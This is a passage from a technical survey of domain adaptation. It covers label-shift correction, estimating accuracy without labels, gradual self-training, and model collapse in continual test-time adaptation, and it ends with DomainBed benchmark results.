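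Blanchard and colleagues showed when partial information about a domain is as good as full knowledge of it. Zhu and colleagues measure how much is missing otherwise. As in their bound on the gain from partial information, let $f_M(x)$ be the best prediction given $M$. Let $f_D(x)$ be the best prediction given the domain $D$, and $\gamma(x,D)$ its margin over the second most likely label. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(x,D)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_M(x)\ne f_D(x)\}\big]\;\le\;L^*_{\text{part}}-L^*_{\text{full}}\;\le\;\Pr\big[f_M(x)\ne f_D(x)\big]$$

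When the domains have identical inputs but opposite labels, the two predictions differ half the time and the margin is 0.8, so the gap must lie between 0.4 and 0.5, and its exact value is 0.4. In the earlier example, where the inputs differed between domains, five unlabelled inputs reduced the gap to less than 0.05.

In practice, unlabelled inputs may contain little information about the right labels. Zhu and colleagues trained a model to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews by unseen reviewers, and gave it 20 other reviews by the same person without their ratings. Accuracy was 73.4%, against 72.2% for pooled ERM, whose result varied by about a point between runs. Perhaps people's writing reveals little about how generously they rate. The model may also have failed to use the information in the reviews, and accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right.

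### Label shift

Under label shift, only the class frequencies change, so the new input distribution is a mixture of the known class distributions, weighted by the new frequencies. If no other frequencies would give the same mixture, the input distribution determines the frequencies and therefore the labelling rule, so Blanchard and colleagues' condition holds.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, recover the frequencies from the outputs of any existing classifier. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones at the source hospital. Under label shift these rates are the same at a new hospital, because the classifier responds only to the inputs. If a share $\pi$ of the new patients is ill, the classifier flags a share $0.9\pi+0.2(1-\pi)$ of them. If it flags 48%, then

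$$\pi=\frac{0.48-0.2}{0.9-0.2}=0.4$$

With more than two classes there is one such equation per class, and the learner solves them together. This works if the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier predicts each class for members of each class, is invertible. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, but a worse one gives a noisier estimate. With 1,000 new patients, the standard error of the flagged share is about 1.6 percentage points. Dividing by $0.9-0.2$ gives a standard error of 2.3 points for the estimated share of ill patients. A classifier that flagged 55% of ill patients and 45% of healthy ones would raise that to about 16 points.

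The correction can change the best prediction for a patient. If 10% of the source patients were ill, only a third of those flagged were ill, so the best guess for a flagged patient was "healthy". At the new hospital, illness is four times as common and health two thirds as common, which multiplies a flagged patient's odds of being ill by six and raises the probability to 75%. Lipton and colleagues use the same ratios, 4 and ⅔, to weight the source patients when they retrain the model.

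We can also calculate the classifier's error rate at the new hospital without labels. It misses 10% of the ill and flags 20% of the healthy, so the error rate is $0.4\times0.1+0.6\times0.2=16\%$. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) extends this calculation to groups, such as men and women, whose rates of illness change by different amounts.

All of this depends on the flagging rates staying fixed. If a new scanner made the classifier flag 43% of healthy patients, 48% of all patients would also be flagged, even with the illness rate still at 10%. Only a flagged share below 20% or above 90% would contradict label shift here. Recent estimators, such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), make the same assumption.

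A learner that uses more than the mean of the unlabelled data can sometimes tell a new scanner from a new mix of patients. The earlier signal, which averages 2 in positive cases and $-2$ in negative ones, has an overall mean that rises from 0 to 1 if a scanner adds 1 to every signal, and also if the share of positive cases rises to 75%. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* proves for Gaussian signals that moving the cut-off to the new mean lowers the error rate after the scanner change but raises it after the change in patients. The learner therefore can't decide from the mean alone whether to move the cut-off, but it can from a histogram, which has equal peaks at $-1$ and 3 after the scanner change and unequal peaks at $-2$ and 2 after the change in patients.

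### Estimating accuracy without labels

Even without adapting a model, it is difficult to estimate its accuracy from unlabelled data, as the flagging example shows. Under covariate shift, a flagged patient at the new hospital has the same one-in-three chance of illness as at the source, and an unflagged one has a 1.4% chance. The classifier's error rate is then $0.48\times\tfrac23+0.52\times0.014\approx33\%$, twice the 16% it has under label shift, although the source data, the classifier and the flagged share are the same in both cases.

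Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that a method for predicting accuracy on the target can work for every classifier only if the assumptions leave exactly one possible labelling rule for the target. This is true even with perfect knowledge of the source domain and of the target's inputs.

Estimating accuracy for arbitrary classifiers is as hard as finding the best predictor. If we know the rule that gives the probability of illness for each input, we can work out every classifier's accuracy. Conversely, suppose two rules are still possible, and take a group of inputs on which one always gives a higher probability of illness than the other. Consider two classifiers that differ only on this group, where one calls every input ill and the other calls every input healthy. The difference between their accuracies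 depends on how common illness is in the group, so it changes with the rule, and at least one of the two accuracies must change too. Garg and colleagues add that if the learner knows only that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift, no single method can be right in both cases.

### Stable features as teachers

A weaker assumption than label shift is that the labelling rule stays fixed for some of the features. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), Eastwood and colleagues use predictions from these stable features as noisy labels. With those labels, they relearn in each new domain how to use the unstable features, which invariant predictors discard.

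The coloured digits have two equally common classes. Shape indicates the right class 75% of the time in every domain, while the relation between colour and class changes. Suppose that in the new domain, 10% of the red digits and 90% of the green ones belong to class 1. The learner isn't given these percentages, but it can label each digit by its shape and count the labels within each colour. It then assigns class 1 to $0.1\times0.75+0.9\times0.25=30\%$ of the red digits. This overstates the true 10% because shape indicates the wrong class 25% of the time.

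The correction is the label-shift formula, applied separately to each colour. If shape is right with probability $\varepsilon_1$ for class 1 and $\varepsilon_0$ for class 0, then

$$\Pr[y=1\mid\text{red}]=\frac{0.30-(1-\varepsilon_0)}{\varepsilon_1-(1-\varepsilon_0)}=\frac{0.30-0.25}{0.75-0.25}=0.1$$

This requires shape to be as reliable among red digits as among green ones. In general, the stable and unstable features must be independent of each other within each class of the new domain. The learner can work out $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ without new labels, because the stable relation and the new domain's inputs determine them. (Eastwood and colleagues draw each noisy label at random with the probability that the stable predictor gives, which changes the values of $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ but not the formula.)

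Independence also lets the learner combine the two features by multiplying their odds when the classes are equally common. If a red digit's shape suggests class 1, the odds of class 1 are $3\times\tfrac19=\tfrac13$, so the predictor follows colour and is right 90% of the time. With the uncorrected 30% error rate for colour, the odds would be $3\times\tfrac37\approx1.3$. The predictor would then follow shape whenever the two features disagreed, and its accuracy would stay at 75%.

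The stable feature only has to be better than chance. A feature that was right 55% of the time would make the denominator 0.1 instead of 0.5. The noise in the estimate would then be five times as large, so the learner would need roughly 25 times as many unlabelled digits. With enough of them, it would still learn the colour rule exactly.

The method raised accuracy on the coloured digits from 70.6% to 88.1%, compared with 89.9% for a model trained on labels from the test domain. On photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where nobody knows whether the independence condition holds, it raised accuracy by between two and three percentage points. Accuracy also rose, from 74.9% to 88.6%, on synthetic data designed to violate the condition. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may have been mild in the test domain, or that a weaker condition may be enough.

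The method is more fragile if the supposedly stable feature changes. Suppose that shape is right only 25% of the time in the new domain, while colour behaves as before. Shape then assigns class 1 to 70% of the red digits. The learner, still assuming that shape is right 75% of the time, estimates that 90% of them are class 1 and follows colour in the wrong direction. Its accuracy is 10%, worse than the 25% it would get from shape alone. The learner can't detect the mistake from the inputs, because a domain with reliable shapes and the opposite colour rule would produce the same ones.

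### Small steps from one domain to the next

Unlabelled data can also reveal the right labels if the domain changes gradually and the learner sees samples as it changes. In the earlier scanner example, where positive cases score 2 and negative ones $-2$, minimising entropy could not correct a scanner that added 3 to every score in a single step.

Now suppose the scanner drifts by 1 a month. After the first month the scores are 3 and $-1$, and the old cut-off of 0 still labels every case correctly. The learner uses these labels to move the cut-off to 1, halfway between the groups. The next month's scores are 4 and 0, which the new cut-off separates. Repeating this each month brings the cut-off to 3 by the third month, with every label correct.

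*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) introduces the name gradual self-training for retraining a model on its own labels at each stage of a gradual shift in the data. The paper tests the method on portraits from American high-school yearbooks, labelled by gender. A model trained on the oldest photographs, up to 1935, correctly classified 75.3% of those from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the target years gave 76.9%, and self-training through the intermediate years in order gave 83.8%. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, the corresponding figures were 31.9%, 33.0% and 87.9%. Self-training on all the unlabelled digits at once gave 38.0%.

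Their error bound for one step uses the ramp loss. This is 1 for a case on the wrong side of the boundary, and falls to 0 for a case on the right side by at least a set margin. Suppose that each class keeps its frequency and that no case moves by more than a fraction $u<1$ of the margin in one step. If the old model gets a case wrong after the move, that case had a loss of at least $1-u$ before it. The share of wrong labels is therefore at most the old loss divided by $1-u$. Each wrong label can count against the new model twice, once when the learner fits the wrong labels and once when the true ones judge it. With $\alpha^*$ for the lowest loss that any linear model in the class can reach on the new domain, this gives

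$$L_{\text{new}}\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-u}\,L_{\text{old}}+\alpha^*+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of unlabelled cases per step. The factor compounds. With $u=0.2$, a source loss of 1% and unlimited unlabelled data, the bound on the final loss is 39% after three steps and vacuous after five. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss really does grow exponentially, so no better analysis can remove this for all problems that meet their assumptions. But a model that starts with no loss, on classes that stay separable by the margin, keeps it at zero if it has enough data. They also prove that there is no accumulation at all if each class is a round Gaussian cloud whose centre moves slowly compared with the distance between the classes. Without that limit, they note, a learner could not distinguish a domain that stayed put from one whose classes swapped places.

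The method relies on regularisation and definite labels because a model already agrees with its own labels. In the scanner example, a cut-off of 0 fits the first month's labels as well as a cut-off of 1 does, and only a preference for a wide margin moves the cut-off. Regularisation supplies that preference, and without it accuracy fell from 82.6% to 76.5% on the portraits and from 83.8% to 45.8% on the digits. Kumar and colleagues also had to train on definite labels instead of probabilities, since the old model already reproduces its own probabilities perfectly.

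The intermediate domains must also move each example towards the target in small steps. Accuracy was only 33.5% when they instead mixed a growing share of fully rotated digits with unrotated ones.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replace the exponential growth with a sum. For $k$ steps with an average Wasserstein distance $\bar W$ between neighbouring domains, their bound is

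$$L_k\;\le\;L_0+O\!\left(k\bar W+\frac{k}{\sqrt m}\right)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{km}}\right)$$

where $\tilde O$ also hides logarithms. Some terms grow with $k$ and another shrinks, so the bound suggests that there is a best number of steps. In experiments on four datasets, the target error did first fall and then rise as steps were added.

The bound is less helpful as a reason to adapt. One of Wang and colleagues' lemmas shows that any fixed model's loss changes between two domains by at most a constant times the distance between them. The direct distance from source to target is never longer than the path $k\bar W$, so the unadapted source model has a guarantee at least as good, up to constants. Kumar and colleagues' one-step bound gives a stronger reason to adapt, because it can guarantee that the loss stays at zero over a path of any length, while the source model may end up wrong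 on every case.

Later methods have achieved higher accuracy. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), which models the path as a continuous movement of features, reports 97.0% on rotated digits and 87.6% on the portraits. In its experiments, removing the intermediate domain hurt performance more than replacing it with a different one.

### Different models with the same entropy

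Even when the unlabelled data contain enough information to determine the right labels, minimising a proxy loss may not recover them. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, an entropy-minimising method that filters its inputs, five times on the same blurred photographs, changing only the random seed.

| Run | Final entropy | Accuracy |
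|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 2 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 3 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 4 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 5 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

The entropies are almost equal, but the accuracies differ by up to 12 points, and the run with the lowest entropy came fourth in accuracy. All five runs improved on the unadapted model's 27.1%. Shamsi and colleagues call the problem underspecification: many different models satisfy the training objective equally well. Another objective might pick out the better models from the same photographs, whereas no method could succeed in the problem with identical inputs.

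Their remedy is to adapt several copies of the normalisation weights at once, push the copies apart so that they don't all settle on the same solution, and average their predictions. On these blurred photographs, single runs averaged 38.4% accuracy, plain averaging reached 47.2%, and the best way of pushing the copies apart reached 54.8%. Across all 15 kinds of corruption the gain was smaller, from 60.6% to 63.4%. Averaging protects against an unlucky run, but each copy still minimises entropy, so averaging doesn't help when every copy makes the same confident mistakes.

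## How updating holds up when the test data keep changing

The gradient theorem for test-time training covers one update on one image, but a deployed model may process batches for months while scanners and patients change. Each update starts from weights that earlier updates have altered, so mistakes on one batch can cause more mistakes on the next. Researchers call this error accumulation, and it is the main reason to doubt that repeated updating is safe.

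### How a model collapses

A model that has accumulated enough errors may predict only a few classes, whatever the input. Entropy minimisation can cause this directly, because predictions that give every case the same label with full confidence have zero entropy. *ZeroSiam* (2025) points out that filtering out unreliable cases, as EATA does, protects only partially, since the remaining cases can still lead to this single-label solution.

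*CAMA* (2026) proves a simple version of this. If a model predicts the same class for every case in a batch, and the predictions have average entropy $\bar H$, the average probability it gives that class is at least $e^{-\bar H}$. In the earlier example of a scanner that added 3 to every score, the model called every case positive, with scores of 5 and 1. The average entropy was 0.31, so the average probability of the positive class had to be at least 73%. Once entropy minimisation has reduced the entropy to 0.01, this lower limit rises to 99%, although half of the cases are negative.

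*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), which concerns medical images, attributes the problem to the shift itself, which moves the clusters of cases while the model's decision boundary stays where it was. The model then predicts some classes too often, and entropy minimisation reinforces this bias. The paper proposes giving each predicted class equal weight in the entropy loss. This can help only while the model still predicts every class, which it no longer did in the scanner example.

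*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) studies collapse in a model with two classes. Each case is a number from a negative or a positive Gaussian cluster. The model keeps an estimated centre and variance for each cluster and assigns each case to the more likely one. It then moves that cluster's estimated centre a fraction $a$ of the way towards the new cases. The model starts with the correct estimates and the data never change, but Hoang and colleagues add errors by relabelling some positive cases as negative.

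Let $e_t$ be the share of positive cases among those labelled negative at step $t$, and $p_0$ the true share of negative cases. Let $D$ be the distance between the true centres, and $d_t$ the expected distance from the estimated negative centre to the true positive one. Hoang and colleagues prove that

$$d_t-d_{t-1}\;\le\;a\,p_0\left(D-\frac{d_{t-1}}{1-e_t}\right)$$

At the start $d=D$, so any mislabelling pulls the negative centre towards the positive cluster. If $e_t$ stayed constant at 10%, the centre would stop after moving a tenth of the way. Collapse requires $e_t$ to keep rising. The movement can cause this, because the decision boundary moves with the centre and leaves more positive cases on the negative side. When the model labels everything negative, $e_t$ equals the true share of positive cases, and the negative cluster covers all the data.

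Hoang and colleagues simulated this with equally common classes centred on 0 and 2. Relabelling 10% of the correctly identified positive cases at every step was enough to merge the clusters, while the same model without the added errors stayed accurate. The theorem can't predict when a real model will collapse, because $e_t$ depends on the true labels, but it suggests that classes with close centres are at greater risk. In an experiment on photographs, a collapsed model labelled almost every animal as a deer and most vehicles as aeroplanes.

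### Going back to the original weights

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested updating on streams of 7.5 million images whose corruptions changed gradually, as when fog turns to rain. On the medium-difficulty streams, a frozen model had 17.3% accuracy, while Tent averaged 1.4%. Every earlier method that updated weights by gradient steps did worse than the frozen model on at least one type of stream or network.

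Press and colleagues' own method, RDumb, minimises entropy on selected images and restores the original weights every 1,000 batches. It reached 38.9% accuracy on the same streams, against 35.4% for EATA, the best of the earlier methods. Resetting loses little accuracy because the model adapts quickly. Without resets, accuracy peaked after about 200 batches and then fell more slowly than it had risen. The reset interval made little difference on the corruptions they used for tuning, where accuracy was 46.0% with a reset every 500 batches, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000.

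Hoang and colleagues ran their models through the same corruptions 20 times, with images of the same class tending to arrive together. The table shows error rates on artificially corrupted photographs from CIFAR-10-C, which has 10 classes, and ImageNet-C, which has 1,000. RoTTA and TRIBE are earlier updating methods, and PeTTA is Hoang and colleagues' own.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, first pass | CIFAR-10-C, 20th pass | ImageNet-C, first pass | ImageNet-C, 20th pass |
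|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| RoTTA | 24.6% | 70.3% | 68.3% | 99.6% |
| TRIBE | 15.3% | 18.0% | 63.6% | 99.9% |
| RDumb | 31.1% | 32.4% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| PeTTA | 24.3% | 23.0% | 65.3% | 60.2% |

TRIBE appears stable on CIFAR-10-C, but Hoang and colleagues saw signs of collapse there too when they extended the test to 40 passes. Stability on one stream is therefore weak evidence of stability on a longer one. PeTTA pulls the model back towards its original behaviour more strongly as the average features of each class drift from their source values. It did better than RDumb here, but it needs feature statistics from the source data, and Hoang and colleagues concede that regularisation can't guarantee that errors will stop accumulating.

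Many updating methods take their pseudo-labels from a "teacher", a running average of the model's past weights. At each step, the teacher typically keeps 99.9% of its old weights and takes 0.1% from the current model. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that the original model's share shrinks geometrically. It is 37% after 1,000 steps and under 1% after 5,000. The rest comes from models trained on the teacher's labels, so averaging delays the build-up of errors but does not prevent it.

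Sójka and colleagues therefore freeze the teacher at the original weights. Over 20 passes through ImageNet-C, freezing it raised accuracy from 7.9% to 31.3% with one training loss and from 22.1% to 36.9% with another. The unadapted model scored 18.0%. A frozen teacher also limits how much the model can learn. With CoTTA, a method that also restores a few random weights at each step, freezing the teacher lowered accuracy on the same data from 52.8% to 35.4%.

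With batches of 64, RDumb had the best average accuracy over the five long streams, 53.3%, against 36.4% for the frozen model and 17.4% for Tent. PeTTA averaged 46.6%, but on a stream from Press and colleagues' benchmark it scored 13.4%, below the frozen model's 16.8%. Hoang and colleagues had measured about 36% for PeTTA on that benchmark. This disagreement makes it hard to rank the stable methods, but RDumb beat the frozen model in both sets of experiments.

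### How long recovery takes

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, ask how many updates a model needs to recover after a shift. At each step, the model predicts the labels of $B$ unlabelled cases and then takes one gradient step on a proxy loss. Let $\psi(\theta)$ and $\ell(\theta)$ be the expected proxy loss and the expected task loss, which uses the true labels, for a model with weights $\theta$ in the current domain. Zhou and colleagues assume that for all weights within some distance of the starting weights,

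$$\langle\nabla\psi(\theta),\nabla\ell(\theta)\rangle\;\ge\;\alpha\,\|\nabla\ell(\theta)\|^2-\zeta$$

The alignment strength $\alpha>0$ measures how strongly the proxy gradient points in a direction that also improves the task, and the bias $\zeta\ge0$ allows for some disagreement. While the squared norm of the task gradient, $\|\nabla\ell\|^2$, is above $\zeta/\alpha$, the $\alpha$ term outweighs the bias and a small enough proxy step lowers the task loss. Below that threshold, the step may raise the loss. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\zeta=0.001$, the threshold is 0.005.

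Zhou and colleagues define excess risk as the model's task loss minus the task loss at the proxy's optimum, the nearby weights where the proxy loss is lowest, rather than that of the best possible model. The recovery complexity $\tau(\varepsilon,\delta)$ is the number of steps after which the probability that the excess risk exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta$ at each later step, provided the domain doesn't change again.

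Successive test cases are often alike, as in video frames, and a batch of similar cases contains less information. Suppose that knowing the past changes the probability of any event $i$ cases later by at most $r^i$. The gradients of two cases $i$ apart then have a covariance of at most $2\sigma^2r^{i/2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one case's gradient. Adding up these covariances shows that the batch gradient has a variance of at most $\sigma^2C/B$, with

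$$C=1+\frac{4\sqrt r}{1-\sqrt r}$$

For independent cases, $C=1$. With $r=0.25$, $C$ is 5, so a batch of 64 may be equivalent to only about 13 independent cases. With $r=0.81$, $C$ is 37, and the batch may be equivalent to fewer than two.

If $\Delta$ is the largest possible size of the shift, measured by Wasserstein distance, and the bias is small enough, plain gradient descent on the proxy loss recovers within

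$$\tau\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{C}{B\alpha^2\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{\Delta+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

steps. The proof follows the expected excess risk from step to step. With $E_1$ for the excess risk just after the shift and $\eta$ for the step size, it shows that

$$\mathbb{E}[E_t]\;\le\;\frac{\zeta}{2\alpha\mu}+(1-2\eta\alpha\mu)^{t-1}E_1+\frac{L\eta}{4\alpha\mu}\left(\frac{\sigma^2C}{B}+G^2\right)$$

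where $\mu$ and $L$ are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the losses, and $G$ is the greatest length of a gradient. The term with $E_1$ is what remains of the damage from the shift, and it shrinks with every step. The term with $\sigma^2$ is noise, which is smaller for smaller steps. Reducing the noise to the order of $\varepsilon$ takes a step size proportional to $B\alpha\varepsilon/C$. Removing the damage takes on the order of $1/(\eta\alpha)$ steps, and substituting this step size gives $C/(B\alpha^2\varepsilon)$.

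Zhou and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any learner that sees the new domain only through noisy proxy gradients:

$$\tau\;\ge\;\Omega\!\left(\frac{C}{B\,\alpha\big(\sqrt{\zeta+2\alpha\varepsilon}+\sqrt\zeta\big)^2}\right)$$

The proof uses two possible domains whose best weights are a distance $s$ apart, far enough that any choice of weights fails in at least one of them. Without bias, this requires $s^2$ of order $\varepsilon$. The average proxy gradients in the two domains differ by only $\alpha s$, and telling them apart despite the noise takes on the order of $\sigma^2C/(B\alpha^2s^2)$ batches. When $\zeta=0$, the lower bound is of order $C/(B\alpha^2\varepsilon)$, the same as the upper bound apart from the logarithm.

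Halving the alignment strength therefore quadruples the recovery time, while halving the batch size or the tolerated error $\varepsilon$ doubles it. The size of the shift matters much less, because with $\varepsilon=0.1$, raising $\Delta$ from 1 to 10 increases the logarithm only from 2.4 to 4.6. In a simulation with one weight and batches of 16, recovery took 19 steps at $\alpha=0.2$, 77 at 0.1 and 322 at 0.05. Zhou and colleagues built the simulation to satisfy their assumptions, so it confirms the formula but doesn't show that deep networks follow it.

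The bounds match only if we treat the permitted failure probability $\delta$ as a constant. The upper bound grows as $1/\delta$, while the lower bound hardly changes when $\delta$ is small. The upper bound has this factor because its proof limits the average excess risk and then applies Markov's inequality, so a 5% failure probability requires the average to be about $\varepsilon/20$.

### What the bias prevents

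The term $\zeta/(2\alpha\mu)$ in the proof doesn't shrink with more steps or larger batches, so it acts as an error floor. The upper bound requires $\zeta/(\alpha\mu)\le\varepsilon\delta/2$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\mu=1$, the bias $\zeta$ can be at most 0.0005. Zhou and colleagues conclude that if this condition fails, no algorithm can guarantee recovery, however long it runs.

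Their proofs don't rule out recovery when the condition fails. The upper bound no longer applies, and the lower bound weakens as $\zeta$ grows. They also assume that the proxy loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped) near the starting weights, so gradient descent with small enough steps gets as close as we like to the proxy's optimum, where the excess risk is zero by definition. Recovery in their sense is therefore possible whatever the bias, though it may take longer.

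Because of the bias, the task loss can stay above its minimum even when the proxy loss reaches its own. Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, the task loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$, and the gradient of the proxy loss is $0.5\,\theta+0.1$. The proxy loss is lowest at $\theta=-0.2$, where the task loss is 0.02 instead of zero. A model that reaches this point has fully recovered by Zhou and colleagues' definition, and more unlabelled data will not remove the remaining 0.02. In general, the task loss at the proxy's optimum is at most $\zeta/(2\alpha\mu)$ above the lowest task loss nearby.

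### From one shift to a long stream

For a stream of $T$ steps with $K$ shifts, Zhou and colleagues bound the expected share of steps on which the model misses its error target:

$$\rho\;\le\;\delta+\frac{(K+1)\,\tau}{T}$$

The model may miss the target throughout the recovery time, which is the $\tau$ steps after the start and after each shift. On every other step, it misses with probability at most $\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, $\tau=20$, 9 shifts and 2,000 steps in total, it misses the target on at most 15% of steps on average. If correlated data made recovery five times as slow, this limit would rise to 55%. With 99 shifts instead of 9, the limit would be 100% even at $\tau=20$, so it would guarantee nothing.

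To cover gradual drift, they divide the stream into segments and treat the data as constant within each. A new segment starts when the data have moved more than $\Delta/2$ from where the current one began, so a stream with total movement $V$ has at most about $2V/\Delta$ shifts. Treating the data as constant raises the error target by $\Lambda\Delta$, where $\Lambda$ depends on how sensitive the losses are to changes in the data. A smaller $\Delta$ reduces this penalty but allows more shifts. With $V=4.5$, $\Delta=1$ gives the 9 shifts above. Reducing $\Delta$ to $0.5$ gives 18 shifts and raises the limit from 15% to 24% for the same recovery time.

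This theorem assumes that the model recovers in every segment. The recovery bound doesn't guarantee this, because it applies to data whose distribution stays constant after a shift, while real data keep drifting within a segment.

The theorem also requires that no single step move the data by more than $\Delta/2$. A sudden jump of size $s$ therefore requires $\Delta\ge2s$ and a penalty of at least $2\Lambda s$. But Zhou and colleagues' lemmas imply that such a jump raises the excess risk of an unadapted model by at most $2\Lambda s$. For a single jump, the theorem's guarantee is thus no better than the one for an unadapted model, and it is informative only when many shifts add up. The proof seems to need the $\Delta/2$ requirement only to limit the size of each shift, so it may be possible to remove it.

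### Measured alignment

Zhou and colleagues measured alignment on corrupted photographs, using the true labels to compute the task gradient. Tent raised accuracy on all 15 kinds of corruption in each of three datasets, and average alignment was positive in all three. The researchers then reordered ImageNet-C so that images of the same class tended to arrive together.

| Correlation between successive images | Average alignment | Change in accuracy with Tent, in points | Corruptions on which Tent helped |
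|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.171 | +14.66 | 15 of 15 |
| Weak | 0.157 | +13.65 | 15 of 15 |
| Moderate | 0.090 | +3.61 | 12 of 15 |
| Strong | −0.028 | −12.65 | 0 of 15 |

The results support the idea that updating fails when the proxy and task gradients disagree. They also show a gap in the theory, which assumes that correlation only adds noise to a gradient that is still right on average. When almost all of a batch comes from one class, the proxy gradient can be systematically wrong. Tent's recomputed normalisation statistics also change with the class frequencies in the batch, as in the earlier example with 90% positive cases. The factor $C$ implies a slower recovery, but Tent made the model worse.

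The comparison between datasets is less convincing. Tent gained the most on CIFAR-10-C (22.96 points), where alignment was weakest (0.066), and the least on CIFAR-100-C (14.13 points), where alignment was strongest (0.705). Recomputing the normalisation statistics may explain much of these gains. In Sójka and colleagues' experiments, that alone raised accuracy from 56.5% to 79.1% on CIFAR-10-C and from 18.0% to 31.4% on ImageNet-C. If Zhou and colleagues measured these gains against the unadapted model, the entropy steps that their theory describes may have contributed little.

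### Why the theory leaves out collapse

The recovery bounds assume that the weights stay near their starting values and that the proxy loss is strongly convex there, with its minimum inside that region. A collapsing model violates these assumptions. When the scanner added 3 to every score, entropy kept falling as the shared shift $b$ grew, so the proxy loss had no minimum. They can also fail when updating works. When the scanner added only 1, entropy minimisation found the right correction even though the average entropy was not convex at the starting point.

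The bounds therefore describe how fast a model recovers if it doesn't collapse, but they can't rule out collapse. RDumb's resets help keep the weights near their starting values, but the model has to adapt again after each one. If we count each reset as another shift, resetting every 1,000 steps with a recovery time of 20 steps adds about 2 percentage points to the limit on missed steps. Resetting can't fix a proxy loss that points the wrong way from the start, as happened under strong correlation.

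### Comparing with the best model at every step

Older theory for changing data uses dynamic regret. This is the learner's total risk over a stream minus the total risk of a comparison sequence that uses the best model for each step:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[L_{P_t}(f_t)-L_{P_t}(f_t^*)\big]$$

Here $P_t$ is the domain at step $t$, $f_t$ is the learner's model, and $f_t^*$ is the best model in the class for that domain.

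Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Test-time Adaptation in Non-stationary Environments via Adaptive Representation Alignment*, prove a bound of this kind for a proxy loss that measures how far the mean and covariance of the test features are from those of the source data. Their algorithm runs several copies of the model, which restart from the original weights at different intervals, and gives more weight to the copies that have recently done better. This avoids choosing one reset interval in advance. If the proxy loss and the models are convex, the regret is at most of order $T^{2/3}V^{1/3}$, where $V$ is now the sum over all steps of the largest change in the loss from one step to the next.

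Ignoring constants, with $V=1$ the average regret per step is at most 0.1 after 1,000 steps and 0.01 after a million. If the loss changes by up to 0.001 at every step, $V$ grows with $T$ and the bound stays at 0.1. The bound doesn't need an alignment assumption because it covers only the proxy loss, not the error rate.

Low regret also allows long failures. An average excess risk of 0.05 over 2,000 steps could come from 100 consecutive steps on which every prediction is wrong. A short recovery time would rule that out. Conversely, Zhou and colleagues show that if the excess risk never exceeds $M$, the average regret against the proxy's optimum is at most $\varepsilon+M\rho$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $M=1$ and the 15% limit, this bound is 0.25 per step, and it doesn't fall as the stream gets longer unless $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ do.

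Stronger results are possible if only the class frequencies change. A learner with labelled source data can then estimate its task loss without bias from unlabelled batches. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) gives a dynamic regret bound that depends on how much the class frequencies vary over the stream. *Online Label Shift* (2023) builds on online regression, in which a learner tracks a moving quantity from noisy observations whose errors average to zero. If the learner estimates the frequencies with a fixed classifier, as in Lipton and colleagues' method, errors in earlier corrections can't affect later estimates.

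## Whether adaptation helps on benchmarks

The theorems on adaptation depend on quantities that nobody can measure without labels, such as the alignment between proxy and task gradients. Benchmarks provide labelled data from several domains, so researchers can train a model on all but one domain and score it on the one they held out. It is still hard to tell from the scores whether adapting helps, because the choice of settings and pretrained weights often affects them more than the method does.

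### DomainBed and what came after

Before 2020, published methods were hard to compare because their inventors used different networks, data and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare them under the same conditions. Two of its seven image collections contain handwritten digits, coloured in one and rotated by various angles in the other. The other five are PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object), VLCS (photographs from four sources), Office-Home (household and office objects), Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) and DomainNet (six visual styles). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid each domain in turn and trained nine methods on the rest, with 20 random settings per method. They ran everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

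DomainBed has three rules for choosing among the 20 settings:

- Source images: hold back a fifth of the images from each source domain and pick the setting that does best on them. This suits a new domain that resembles the sources.
- Source domains: leave out one source domain at a time and pick the setting that does best on the omitted domains. This assumes that all domains come from one meta-distribution.
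- Target labels: pick the setting that does best on labelled images from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to compare methods, since it requires access to the test domain.

The table shows average accuracy over the seven collections.

| Rule for choosing settings | Pooled ERM | IRM | Best rival to pooled ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source images | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
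| Source domains | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Target labels | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

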